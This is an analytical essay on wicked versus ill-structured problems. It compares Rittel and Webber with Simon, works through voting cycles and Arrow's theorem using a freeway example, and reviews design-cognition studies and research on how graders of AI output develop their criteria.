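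Rittel argued that even constraints are decisions rather than plain facts. His example is a company that transports prefabricated building parts by truck. The lowest underpass in the area limits the height of the load. The company could pay to raise the underpass or carry the part over it by helicopter, so accepting the limit is a decision, which Rittel called one of resignation. He said this of every constraint, which goes too far, because nobody decided how much weight a steel beam can bear. But it does apply to budgets, deadlines, site boundaries and much else that a brief presents as given.

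Dividing a judgment into smaller ones does not free the planner from judging. To decide whether a plan is good enough, a planner can judge its capital cost, maintenance cost and safety separately, and then divide the capital cost into construction, site and roofing. Every branch still ends in what Rittel called an off-hand judgment, one that somebody makes without further reasons. If each judgment splits into three, two rounds of splitting leave nine of them, so a more systematic planner has to make more off-hand judgments. But nine small questions may be easier to agree on than one large one, and a surveyor can answer some of them by estimating a price.

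In the lecture, Rittel also gave an early opinion about what computers could contribute. He thought that having ideas was the easiest thing in the world and that even a computer might help with it, but that a computer could not help narrow the ideas down, because that takes judgment. Taken literally, the claim about narrowing is wrong, because a program that is given w can discard one of the two routes at once. It holds only for the choice of w.

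### No test and no natural end

A chess player who has found a mate in three knows the problem is solved, but a planner can always try to do better, and stops because time, money or patience has run out. Rittel derived this from two paradoxes. Being rational means working out the consequences of an action before taking it. But working them out also takes time and money, so a planner should first work out the consequences of doing that, and so on, and can never begin. Every consequence also has further consequences, so a planner who did begin could never finish.

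In practice, people escape the regress by deciding how much effort a question is worth. A council could give its planners a good stopping rule, such as to stop at the first route that costs less than a certain sum and displaces fewer than 60 families. But the planners have no one whose rule the commuters and the families would all accept, so the second property on the list seems to depend on the third.

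The third property is that solutions are good or bad, not true or false. Qualified chemists can check a proposed formula independently and will normally agree. With a city plan, many parties are equally entitled to judge, and none of them can set the rules for the rest. If one resident calls the plan grand and another calls it lousy, Rittel saw no way to rank one verdict above the other. The important difference is this lack of an agreed judge. The phrase "good or bad" doesn't capture it, because one delivery route can also be better than another, and a machine can measure by how much. Rittel and Webber first present the lack of an agreed judge as a fact about society. They argue for it only later in the paper, where they say that no theory can combine everyone's preferences into one measure of social welfare. Courts and elected councils can decide whether a city will build a freeway, but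 people can go on disputing whether it should.

There is also no later test of a solution. A freeway causes what Rittel and Webber called waves of repercussions, and a bad one next year may outweigh all the good so far. The freeway might shorten commutes in its first year but empty a shopping street by its tenth. A full assessment would have to wait until the repercussions ended.

This argument proves more than Rittel and Webber wanted. A passenger absorbed in a sudoku may miss a stop, and with it a job interview, but nobody would call the solution wrong, because people agreed beforehand that only the digits count. People have not agreed which of the freeway's consequences count, or for how long. If a city agreed to judge the freeway only by travel times after five years, it would have a test, but the shop owners would have good reason to object to it.

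### No practice runs

An attempt to solve a wicked problem has lasting effects on other people, whereas a lost game of chess rarely matters to anyone except the players. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then simply remove it, because the homes are gone and the money is spent. Pupils taught an experimental curriculum carry its effects into adult life. Rittel and Webber added that every attempt to correct such a decision creates another wicked problem.

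This is convincing for large public works, but it fits some of Rittel and Webber's own cases less well. They list adjusting a tax rate as a wicked problem, but a legislature can change the rate again the next year, even though people will already have paid tax at the earlier rate. Trials also don't always have to involve the whole population. Arrhenius and Roussos point out in *The wicked, wicked problems* that economists have since used field experiments to study how to reduce poverty.

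Another reason Rittel and Webber distrusted trials is that the results might not carry over. A city building a subway may resemble San Francisco in its layout and downtown, but its people may commute differently or live in different places, and those differences may outweigh the similarities. The planner should therefore avoid deciding too early what type of solution to use, whereas a mathematician can use the same method for every quadratic equation.

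Rittel and Webber assert this more than they argue for it, saying that there might always be one more difference of overriding importance. Any two patients with pneumonia might also differ in such a way, yet doctors still prescribe antibiotics. One has to find out case by case how well a solution transfers. The subway example supports only the advice that planners should check who rides the trains before copying San Francisco.

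### Blame, and the morality of taming

The last property is that planners can be blamed for being wrong. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Rittel and Webber described scientific theories as guesses that other scientists try to refute, and nobody blames a scientist whose honest guess turns out to be false. Planners are treated differently because they aim to improve the place where people live, and those people have to live with the mistakes.

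Planners are held responsible for their mistakes, but so are people who work on tame problems. An engineer who miscalculates the load on a bridge will be blamed for the error, which anyone with the formula can check. In both cases, blame depends on the stakes. Wicked problems are different because the planner answers to people who disagree about what would count as a mistake.

Rittel and Webber also called it "morally objectionable" to treat a wicked problem as though it were tame, to tame one too early, or to refuse to recognise that social problems are wicked. They said little about why, but Churchman had given one reason in 1967. Operations researchers tend to find a rational, feasible solution to one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to somebody else, presumably a manager. Churchman described this as taming the growl, so that the beast no longer shows its teeth before it bites.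 The manager then wrongly believes that the danger has passed. Churchman concluded that it is wrong to tame part of a wicked problem without taming the whole.

Taken strictly, that principle would forbid nearly everything, because nobody can tame the whole of a wicked problem. Churchman knew that management scientists would find it ridiculous. Their obvious defence is that they can tell the manager they have tamed only part of the problem. Churchman doubted that this was enough, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that most of the work is done, even if the scientists add a note to the contrary. He ended by asking, without answering, whether informing the manager means protecting oneself legally or trying to reach a shared understanding of what the analysis left out. Rittel and Webber's wording is milder, since they object to taming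 a wicked problem prematurely, which leaves room for taming it at the right time.

Rittel gives another reason in his lecture, which concerns the public more than the manager. Every step in a plan includes a premise about what ought to be the case, and this premise comes from the planner's moral and political attitudes, not from professional expertise. Nobody can recover these premises from the finished plan. A resident who reads only that the northern route came out best cannot tell that the planner valued a home at 6 commuter-hours a day, or that a value of 7 would have changed the computer's recommendation to the southern route.

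## Is a wicked problem different in kind from an ill-structured one?

Every wicked problem is also ill-structured, because it has no definite test. But many ill-structured problems, such as designing a house for a single client, are not wicked. The client can settle an argument about the kitchen by choosing. In the freeway case, there is no one whom all the residents would accept to decide how many commuter-hours a home is worth, and more memory or computing power would not supply such a person. In that respect, a wicked problem differs in kind from other ill-structured problems, although Simon's account already covers most of Rittel and Webber's list.

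### The two lists compared

Simon's paper does not cite Rittel and Webber's article, which came out the same year, so later readers have had to match the two accounts themselves. The table lists each of Rittel and Webber's ten properties beside the nearest of Simon's six characteristics, whose numbers are in brackets.

| Property of a wicked problem | What Simon's list already covers | What the property adds |
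|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Nobody can lay down the problem space or collect the relevant knowledge beforehand (2, 4) | People want different formulations |
| 2. No stopping rule | No definite test (1) | Little |
| 3. Good or bad, not true or false | No definite test (1) | Several people have an equal right to judge |
| 4. No immediate or ultimate test | No definite test and no accurate prediction of effects (1, 5) | People disagree about which effects count, and for how long |
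| 5. Every attempt counts | No accurate prediction of effects (5) | Other people bear lasting consequences |
| 6. No complete list of solutions or moves | No complete problem space (2, 3) | People dispute which moves are acceptable |
| 7. Essentially unique | Stored knowledge may not fit the new case (4) | A warning about precedents |
| 8. Symptom of another problem | No fixed boundary to the problem space (2) | A choice of the level at which to intervene |
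| 9. Many possible explanations | No accurate laws from which to predict effects (5) | People may favour the explanation that suits them |
| 10. No right to be wrong | Nothing | Liability for harm to others |

The third column is mostly about other people, who judge the result, live with the damage and hold the planner responsible. Of these additions, only the number of judges separates wicked problems from other problems, because moves on a real chessboard are also irrevocable and people hold bridge engineers responsible for their mistakes.

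Simon called a whole game of chess ill-structured. Rittel and Webber's example of a tame problem was only a mate in five moves, but the whole game would also count as tame on their account, because its rules cover every situation and both players accept them. Playing chess is therefore both ill-structured and tame, so "ill-structured" does not mean the same as "wicked".

Disagreement about how to formulate a problem does not make it wicked either. Dunn's *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis* retells a story from the management theorist Russell Ackoff about an office building where the elevators were slow and the tenants threatened to leave. Consulting engineers offered to add elevators, install faster ones or control them by computer, but the manager found that the rents justified none of these. Then an assistant in human resources suggested putting full-length mirrors in the elevator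 lobbies, which gave people something to look at and made the waits seem short. In Dunn's terms, the engineers had made an error of the third type, solving the wrong problem.

This problem had no complete list of solutions, and the people involved saw it in several ways. But everyone eventually accepted the mirrors because they could all tell whether the complaints had stopped. A freeway planner is very unlikely to find a remedy like that.

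### Three ways a test can be missing

A problem may lack a definite test because the test takes too many resources to apply, because someone has a criterion in mind but has not stated it, or because people dispute the criterion or have not formed one yet. We can tell these cases apart by asking what would remove the difficulty.

Enough computation would determine the best move in chess. Computers have already worked out the exact result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, so a program can look up whether a move in such an endgame keeps a win. When all 32 pieces are on the board, the program has to estimate how good a move is.

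A complete and accurate report from the client would be enough to establish the client's unstated wishes. An architect can ask questions, show drawings or visit the client's present home. Some wishes will emerge only when the client sees a drawing, but the architect has just one person to consult, and that person's answer settles the matter.

Even if every commuter and every family near the freeway told the planner fully and accurately what they wanted, the planner would still have to decide whose wishes should give way. Other residents may have nothing to report because they have never considered, say, whether blocking the traffic noise with a wall is worth losing a view. In both cases, the planner cannot get a finished standard just by asking. The residents have to form one or accept some way of deciding without one.

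Simon's mechanism handles the first two situations fairly well, using approximate scores and what it can learn about the client. In the freeway case, it could add the commuters' wish for a fast road and the families' wish to keep their homes as constraints, and then find that no route satisfies both. As with the battleship's speed and armour, nothing in the mechanism determines which constraint to relax. A stored rule, such as "take the cheapest route", would let the solver continue, but whoever wrote the rule would have settled the dispute.

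Real problems often combine these situations. Dunn describes the canals of Florida, where residents worry that the water is rising. An analyst could make the problem look well-structured by writing an equation that relates the height of the water to the number of spillways and the level of the holding pools, but the residents disagree about how fast the sea is rising, whether they should pay for spillways, and how pure the pool water must be to count as drinkable. Better measurements can narrow the first disagreement. They can also inform the argument about purity, because doctors know something about what contaminants do, but they can't show whether the residents should pay.

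### A majority that goes in circles

A planner who knew everyone's preferences might still be unable to choose by adding them up. In the following example, a city has 100 voters in three groups and can build its freeway along the northern route, along the southern route or through a toll tunnel. Everyone agrees about what each option would cost and destroy.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
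|---|---|---|---|
| 40 commuters | North | South | Tunnel |
| 35 residents of the southern district | Tunnel | North | South |
| 25 shop owners on the northern route | South | Tunnel | North |

The commuters want the fastest road and dislike the toll. The southern residents want a tunnel or, failing that, a road somewhere else. The shop owners hope a southern road will bring customers past their shops without requiring the shops to be knocked down. Each group's ranking makes sense on its own.

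When voters compare the routes two at a time, North beats South by 75 votes to 25, and South beats the tunnel by 65 to 35. If the majority were consistent, North would also beat the tunnel, but the tunnel beats North by 60 to 40. Whichever option the city picks, a majority would prefer a specific alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

A council could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If it starts with North against South, North wins and then loses to the tunnel. If it starts with South against the tunnel, South wins and then loses to North. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the voting order can choose which option wins.

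Another method gives each option two points for a first place and one for a second. North then wins with 115 points, against 95 for the tunnel and 90 for South, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer the tunnel to North. Suppose the council then learns that the southern ground is too soft to build on and removes South from the list. With two options left, the tunnel beats North by 60 points to 40 under the same method. Removing the option that came last has changed the winner, even though no voter has changed their mind.

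Such circles don't always arise. If the shop owners disliked the toll so much that they ranked the tunnel last, North would beat both other options. The example shows only that a group can know everyone's ranking and still lack a common criterion. A larger knowledge base would not help in this case, because no facts are missing and each person's wishes are clear.

### What Arrow's theorem adds and assumes

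One might hope for a cleverer voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved, in work published in 1950 and 1951, that none can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. Write R₁ for the first person's ranking of the options, R₂ for the second person's, and so on up to Rₙ. A rule F turns these into one ranking R for the whole group:

R = F(R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ).

Arrow's requirements, in a common modern form, are these:

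- F produces a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks option A above option B, then R ranks A above B.
- The order of A and B in R depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts a third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's preference.

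Arrow showed that no rule of this type meets all four requirements when there are at least three options and a finite group of two or more people. Majority voting on pairs fails the first requirement because it can rank the options in a circle. The points method fails the third, which is why removing the southern route changed the order of the other two.

Arrow's theorem assumes that F receives only rankings, so F cannot reflect that one family would be devastated to lose its home while a commuter barely cares about three minutes. If the city could measure such gains and losses on a common scale, it could add them up and the theorem would not apply. But somebody would have to choose the scale, which is the same decision as choosing w, the number of commuter-hours that a home is worth.

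The first requirement is also demanding, because F has to work for every combination of rankings, however odd. Suppose the city is choosing only how much to spend, and each voter has an ideal sum and likes other sums less the further they are from it. A majority will then prefer the middle voter's ideal to any other sum, though there may be a tie if the number of voters is even. Budget debates can sometimes be put in this form. The three freeway options don't fit it, because the voters care about tolls, homes and customers, which don't fall on a single scale.

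Rittel and Webber's claim that no theory can combine everyone's preferences into one measure of welfare is therefore too strong if it is based on Arrow. He excluded a certain kind of rule, not every fair decision. A city can still compensate the families, which changes the options, or follow a procedure that people accept even when they lose.

A harder objection is that one person's preferences can form the same circle. Suppose a client compares three designs on cost, daylight and quiet, and the rankings on these concerns follow the pattern of the three groups' rankings in the table. If the client prefers whichever design is better on two concerns out of three, the client's preferences go in a circle too. Dorst observes that subjectivity enters Simon's house example even though it has only one stakeholder. So conflicting criteria are not unique to wicked problems. However, the client is entitled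 to settle the conflict by deciding that quiet matters most and picking a design, whereas a commuter who says that speed matters most has only restated one side of the argument.

### Simon on planning without final goals

Simon did write about planning for many people. The chapter on social planning in *The Sciences of the Artificial* grew out of lectures he gave at Berkeley, where Rittel and Webber taught. He recognises there that society is a difficult client. The people being planned for are designers themselves, and they will use whatever the planner builds for their own purposes.

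Simon proposed giving up the idea of a final goal. Nobody can foresee the distant effects of a plan, so its main result is the situation in which the next generation will start planning. What people call final goals are then standards for choosing that starting point. Simon suggested leaving successors with as many alternatives as possible, avoiding commitments they cannot undo, and passing on more knowledge. He compared the process to painting in oils, in which each patch of colour gives the painter new ideas about what to do next. In his urban example, the rebuilding of central Pittsburgh, each stage created a new starting point for further design, so he saw little point in asking whether the later stages had carried out the original plan.

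This goes well beyond the 1973 retrieval mechanism, and it answers part of Rittel and Webber's case. A planner who expects to revise the plan does not need a stopping rule. If every attempt has lasting effects, the planner has a reason to build the freeway in stages or to try a bus lane first.

Simon's approach does less to address disagreement between stakeholders. A painter works alone and can reject yesterday's patch of blue without consulting anyone. To leave "as many alternatives as possible", a planner must judge which alternatives matter more, and residents disagree about that. Demolishing 200 homes closes off alternatives for the families, while leaving the homes in place may close off jobs for people who can't reach the other side of the city. Simon's standard works best when one option is clearly easier to reverse and does little harm to anyone.

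### Is "wicked" a useful category?

The distinction between problems with and without an agreed judge could still hold even if Rittel and Webber's concept of a wicked problem were abandoned. Several critics think the concept does more harm than good. Arrhenius and Roussos call its list of ten properties a hodgepodge of truisms, features of decision-making in general and claims that social science has overtaken. The concept covers every societal problem if read broadly and almost none if read narrowly. Later writers have proposed so many shorter definitions that readers often cannot tell what "wicked" means.

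Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts and found that they saw few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. This counts against the narrow reading, which requires a wicked problem to have all ten properties. Even common properties will rarely all occur together. If each applied to 80% of policy problems, independently of the others, only about 11% of problems would have all ten. Rittel and Webber offered the properties as things planners should be alert to, and Peters and Tarpey similarly conclude that the presence or absence of particular attributes can still help people understand a problem. Experts' perceptions are also an imperfect guide, because an expert used to one way of framing a problem may underestimate how many others there are.

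Arrhenius and Roussos also object that Rittel and Webber mistook a simplified model of engineering for the whole of science. Natural scientists, too, face problems that are hard to define and have no clear test. Their example is climate sensitivity, roughly how much the Earth eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. How researchers model it affects later results of great political importance, so a technical disagreement takes on some of the complexity of a social one. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (Newman and Head, 2017) makes a similar point about policy. It examines climate change, genetically modified food and fracking, disputes in which science is central, and concludes that the usual division between technical problems and wicked social ones does not hold.

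These critics are right that "scientific" does not mean "tame", but the Earth will warm by some amount whatever people want, and a researcher whose estimate is far off can eventually find out. That test is slow and expensive, which makes it more like the chess player's than the planner's. How much warming a country should accept for cheaper energy is a different question, which even a perfect climate model would not answer. A single policy debate usually contains both questions, so sorting whole debates into "technical" and "social" was unlikely to work.

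Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept altogether, on philosophical and practical grounds. They argue that the policy sciences had better ways of describing public problems before Rittel and Webber wrote. One can accept much of this and still find the freeway argument sound, because it doesn't depend on the word "wicked", only on stakeholders having conflicting aims and no judge whom they all accept.

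Some design theorists criticise the contrast because they think wickedness is the normal condition. *Wicked problems revisited* (Coyne, 2005) suggests that the deviation is professionalism that treats formal rules, set goals and calculation as the norm of rationality. This fits Simon's remark that problems are generally ill-structured until someone formalises them. It also fits Dorst's view that a design problem is a collection of smaller problems around the challenge in the brief, and that designers partly create this collection as they work.

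Sweeting (2024), in *Tame Problems, Wicked Possibilities*, goes further and holds that "wicked" and "tame" describe the range of ways in which people perceive and respond to problems, not the problems themselves. This is partly right, because an official can make the freeway look tame by announcing that only travel time counts. But the situation is harder to change than the response, because the announcement will not make the families agree, and they could still sue.

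### Degrees of wickedness

Most recent writers who still use the concept treat wickedness as a matter of degree. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, arrange problems in a grid of nine types, from tame to very wicked. One axis is whether the problem and its solution are clear, and the other is how knowledge, interests and values are divided among the people involved. They use the grid to suggest which kinds of collaboration suit each type of problem. They also think that calling for wicked problems to be "solved" sets an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and that governments should aim for progress instead.

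Progress is a more sensible aim, but it still needs a criterion for success. If a new bus lane shortens commutes but takes parking spaces away from shops, commuters will call it progress and shop owners may not. The advice to aim for progress is most useful where people can agree that one situation is better than another without agreeing on an ideal.

Researchers were still proposing classifications along these lines in 2026. A July brief from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) summarises one that sorts problems by how complex the system is and how far stakeholders diverge. The Covid-19 pandemic is an example of high divergence, because governments, health experts, businesses and citizens often disagreed about how to balance health, economic activity and personal freedom.

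Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered*, applies a similar grid to AI projects. One axis is how well people understand the causes at work in a system, and the other is how far they agree about objectives and trade-offs. This gives four types of problem, each with its own advice:

| | People agree on objectives | People dispute objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Causes understood | Tame: use standard AI methods | Value-contested: map the system and show the trade-offs |
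| Causes uncertain | Knowledge-deficient: explore scenarios and look for robust plans | Fully wicked: do all of this, then monitor the system and be ready to revise it |

Adjusting a wind farm's turbines to produce as much electricity as possible is a tame problem, because the objective is clear and anyone can measure the output. Monitoring wildlife with AI is not a tame problem, because it can change how people use land and enforce rules, and the people affected have different aims.

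The grid improves on Simon's single scale because it separates ignorance from disagreement. The city with three routes belongs in the value-contested corner, since everyone there knows what each route would do. A chess player has a settled goal but can't be sure where each move will lead. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2016) supports Simon's claim that the same information-processing principles apply to puzzles and design problems, though they apply differently as problems become less structured. This is compatible with a second axis, because people may use the same mental processes to play chess and to plan a road, but only the road planners also need other people to accept what they decide.

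Pérez-Ortiz's advice for value-contested problems includes finding the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on one criterion without losing on another. If the earlier two-route example also had a western route that saved 1,900 commuter-hours a day and destroyed 60 homes, a computer could discard it without knowing what a home is worth, because the southern route saves 2,000 hours and destroys 50 homes. The computer still could not choose between the northern and southern routes. The method also assumes that only hours and homes matter, and a family with a favourite park on the southern route would disagree.

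Pérez-Ortiz's use of "wicked" also supports the complaint that the word has no stable meaning. The paper counts changing conditions and feedback among the properties of wicked problems, and one of its first illustrations of systemic risk is a warmer ocean that produces swarms of jellyfish, which clog the cooling intakes of coastal power plants and force them to shut down. That chain of events is hard to predict, but it doesn't depend on people having conflicting goals, so engineers could treat it as a knowledge-deficient problem and look for a better filter.

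People can disagree about where a problem belongs on the axis of agreement. If the city asks only commuters about the freeway, it will find broad consensus and may conclude that the problem is tame. If it also asks the families, the problem moves to the other side of the grid. Someone therefore has to decide who counts as a stakeholder before measuring how much the stakeholders disagree.

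## Do success criteria emerge while people work on such problems?

Simon's architect and Rittel and Webber's planners both learn what counts as a good solution partly by trying to produce one. Neither 1973 paper gives much evidence that real people work this way. Simon relied on the recordings of one composer, a 1923 article about battleships and an architect he invented, while Rittel and Webber relied on examples. Since then, psychologists have recorded designers, policy experts and people who grade the output of AI systems. Many of these people added or revised criteria as they worked. Showing that a criterion did not exist beforehand is much harder, because a client who first mentions street noise in the second hour of a meeting may have hated it for years.

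### Designers and puzzle solvers

Vinod Goel and Peter Pirolli compared designers with people solving puzzles. *Knowledge and Processes in Design* (Pirolli, 1992) describes twelve sessions of about two hours in which architects, mechanical engineers and designers of training courses thought aloud as they worked. The architects had to design an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, the engineers a machine to replace its clerks, and the course designers a package to teach secretaries a text editor. The researchers compared these sessions with six published recordings of people working on mathematics, logic and number puzzles.

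People can solve one of the puzzles, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, without asking what the sum is for. Each letter stands for a digit, and D is 5. The solver can start in the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and a 1 carries over.

Goel and Pirolli split the recordings into statements of about eight seconds and classified each one. About 25% of the statements that developed a design were problem structuring, their term for supplying information that the problem lacked. In the puzzles the figure was 0.3%. Designers did most of their structuring at the start but came back to it throughout the session. In the three design sessions that the researchers analysed most closely, 22% of the structuring statements concerned people and 10% concerned purposes. By the time the designers were settling details, only 2% of statements concerned people and none concerned purposes, while three quarters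 were about the physical or textual structure of what they were designing. Nearly half the information used during structuring came from the brief and the experimenter, who played the client, but almost none did later.

These figures do not count new criteria. A designer who asks how many secretaries will take the course is structuring the problem, but the answer is only a fact. One architect, however, came to a different idea of what would make the project a success. The experimenter had asked for a post office on a small triangular site. Looking down at the site from a ninth-floor balcony, the architect asked whether the design could go beyond it. The experimenter said no, and the architect replied that a real client would get a proposal for the whole space between the buildings, to make it more communal.

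Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, explains why success criteria do not emerge while people solve puzzles. The rules of a puzzle define it, so someone who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess. But an architect who persuades a client to renovate the old house instead of building a new one is still designing. Unlike Rittel, Goel treats only social and economic constraints as negotiable, not the laws of nature. The designers in his study also decided for themselves when to stop, based on taste, professional standards and the client's expectations. Only 1.3% of their statements came from explicit deduction, compared with 41% for people solving number puzzles.

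The designers were experienced professionals, while the people solving the logic and number puzzles were undergraduates, and none of the puzzle sessions lasted longer than 40 minutes. Goel and Pirolli chose extreme cases on purpose, to make any difference easy to see. Some of the gap may therefore come from expertise or the length of the task. Still, 25% is about eighty times 0.3%, and an expert seems unlikely to spend a quarter of their time asking what DONALD + GERALD should achieve.

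Two other results support Simon's claim that ill-structured problems need no new kind of process. Goel found it difficult to tell the two kinds of problem apart at the level of single states and moves, and the differences appeared only over longer stretches of work. Pirolli describes a program of about 300 rules, built to reproduce what one of the course designers had written, in the same order. However, the researchers wrote the rules after studying that designer's session, so they already knew what the designer had thought important.

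### Soviet crops and railway litter

James Voss and colleagues (1983) asked people to imagine running the Soviet agriculture ministry and having to raise crop production after several poor years. The participants included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, students, and chemistry professors. The specialists devoted about 24% of their answers to working out what the problem was, and the students about 1%. The specialists tended to look for an underlying cause, such as too little investment in farming, and then argued at length for a remedy. The students mostly listed separate fixes. The chemists answered much as the students did, so general scientific training was apparently not enough to produce the specialists' approach.

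This complicates the comparison between design and puzzles. The Soviet agriculture problem was about as ill-structured as a problem can be, yet the students hardly structured it. People don't necessarily look for the criteria a problem is missing. Someone who knows little about farming can answer the question as it stands and feel finished.

Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross (2001) studied how a problem changes during the work by recording nine experienced industrial designers, who each spent about two and a half hours designing a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers found a promising part of the problem, turned it into an idea for a solution, and then reconsidered the problem in light of that idea, rather than settling the problem before solving it. For example, once a designer had thought of keeping newspapers apart from other litter, a bin that mixed them looked worse than it had before.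 Dorst and Cross called this the co-evolution of problem and solution.

Drawings can have the same effect. In an experiment by Goel that Pirolli summarises, industrial and graphic designers produced more alternatives and reinterpreted their drawings more often when they could sketch freehand than when they had to use precise drafting-style diagrams. A designer might draw a light bulb, see a human head in it, and follow that idea instead. Simon's retrieval mechanism allows for this, since it responds to drawings as well as to memories. But neither experiment shows whether the standard for judging the new idea was also new. A designer who decides to separate newspapers, for example, may already have cared about recycling before the experiment.

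### Do the two kinds of problem need different abilities?

If structuring a problem is a separate skill, people who are good at puzzles may be poor at design. The educational psychologist David Jonassen arranged types of problem on a scale that researchers have used to study this. Reed's examples run from solving a Rubik's Cube and factoring a quadratic equation, through deciding whether to change jobs and finding out why a car won't start, to designing a bridge and resolving a crisis. Jonassen held that ill-structured problems have several solutions and that it is uncertain which concepts and rules apply.

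The scale is useful for planning lessons, but like Simon's, it doesn't distinguish between lacking knowledge and lacking a standard for judging answers. A doctor may not know which concepts apply to a strange set of symptoms, but the patient either has the disease or doesn't. By contrast, whether someone should change jobs depends on what they want from a job.

Gregory Schraw and colleagues (1995) gave undergraduates both well-defined and ill-defined problems, and found that performance on one kind did not predict performance on the other. The students' beliefs about knowledge, such as how certain it can be, were related only to their performance on the ill-defined problems. Namsoo Shin, Jonassen and Steven McGee (2003) found more overlap between the two kinds of problem among ninth-grade students who used an astronomy simulation. Knowledge of astronomy and skill in justifying an answer predicted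 scores on both kinds. How well students monitored their own thinking and their attitude to science also predicted scores on unfamiliar ill-structured problems.

Part of the separation may come from the marking. A well-defined answer is right or wrong, but an open-ended one needs a human marker, and inconsistent marking weakens any correlation. Under the usual assumptions,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

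If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, researchers will observe a correlation of only about 0.32. The markers also apply their own criteria. If they reward well-justified answers, students who are good at justification will score well for that reason alone.

Goel's *Dissociation of Design Knowledge* describes PF, a 57-year-old architect with a graduate degree from Yale, whom Goel and Jordan Grafman studied in 2000. After an injury mainly to the right prefrontal cortex, PF still had excellent scores for intelligence and memory and could draw as well as before, but could no longer design. The researchers asked PF and a healthy 54-year-old architect to reorganise their laboratory in two hours, without a budget. Both architects called the task easy.

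Both also raised similar issues, including noise, meetings, private space and how people would move around. The healthy architect had largely finished structuring the problem after a quarter of the session, then developed one early diagram of people's movements through a series of related drawings. This architect considered the laboratory's social hierarchy and gave the scientists roomier workstations in the corners. PF spent two thirds of the session structuring the problem, then drew three largely unrelated fragments. After 87 minutes PF proposed starting again, complaining of several contradictory directions "with not a kind of anchor to work from".

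One patient and one comparison are not enough to establish Goel's conclusion that the brain has a separate mechanism for the vague, overlapping ideas of early design. Neurologists have better evidence that producing speech is separate from understanding it, because they found some patients who had mainly lost the ability to produce speech and others who had mainly lost the ability to understand it. Without a patient who has the opposite problem to PF's, we can't rule out that redesigning a laboratory is simply harder than an intelligence test.

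The case does show that a person can have criteria without being able to use them. PF had asked what the laboratory's users needed, but those needs had little influence on the first drawings. PF's professional knowledge also seemed intact, which counts against Simon's suggestion that well-structured and ill-structured problems may differ only in the size of the knowledge base. Simon could reply that the injury had damaged the mechanism that retrieves and applies knowledge.

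### Simon's claim after forty years

Reed spent six months in 1975 working with Simon on a puzzle in which five missionaries and five cannibals cross a river in a boat for three, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries. That was one reason he returned to Simon's paper four decades later, when he asked whether such research was relevant to ill-structured problems. His 2016 review compares how people represent a problem, search for a solution, use analogies and draw on stored knowledge in four settings, from puzzles to design.

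He found the same processes in every setting, but with different effects. In the river puzzle, people who learned of one useful intermediate position needed 20 moves on average instead of 30. Designers also divide their work into smaller goals, but they keep returning to parts they have already worked on. Analogies help people solve puzzles, yet people who saw example toys before inventing their own produced toys like the examples, even when the researchers told them not to copy. Knowledge can also make a design task nearly routine. Three experienced programmers had to design software for indexing a book. One remembered most of a suitable design and needed little planning, while another had to backtrack to correct mistakes.

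Reed therefore sides with Simon that the same principles apply to all problems. The evidence supports this, but it is hard to think of a finding that would contradict a claim as general as Reed's remark that all problems require a search for a solution. The review also covers how people search in much more depth than where they get the standard for judging what they find. For example, someone inventing a toy can use analogy to come up with a rotating hook, but still needs to decide whether a child would like it.

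### People who grade AI output

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of grading rather than designing. A model had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each name. Nine professionals who build products with language models had up to 40 minutes to assemble automatic checks for this output. They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria and asked them to mark individual outputs as good or bad.

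Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria as they grade. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift".

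The study is too limited to support the researchers' inference that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. It had nine participants, and most of them worked on a task the researchers had supplied. None of them had a product that depended on these tweets, and a developer who did might have started with firmer requirements. The change from "all" to "most" may also have been a concession to what the model could do. Similarly, a client who gives up a courtyard after seeing the price has changed the brief but may still want the courtyard just as much.

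*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tests a method that revises a marking scheme by learning from experts' comments on particular passages. In one case, the method added criteria for organisation, clear wording, synthesis of earlier literature and positive feedback. In four of six fields, the revision also brought the scheme closer overall to a reference scheme. This suggests that the comments contained standards that experts in those fields already shared but the initial scheme had missed.

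### Were the criteria there all along?

People may hold most of their criteria from the beginning and only voice them late. Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleased that the tool's suggestions reflected what they wanted, although people may also agree to a sensible suggestion they had never considered. Shankar and colleagues also report that some participants held criteria they had not put into words.

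Their example is a rule against hashtags. One participant took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike", and another that it should list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. Each participant seems to have had a clear wish that the rule expressed badly. But the first refined the rule only after grading several outputs, so the researchers note that this could equally be criteria drift. Watching people grade doesn't show which explanation is right.

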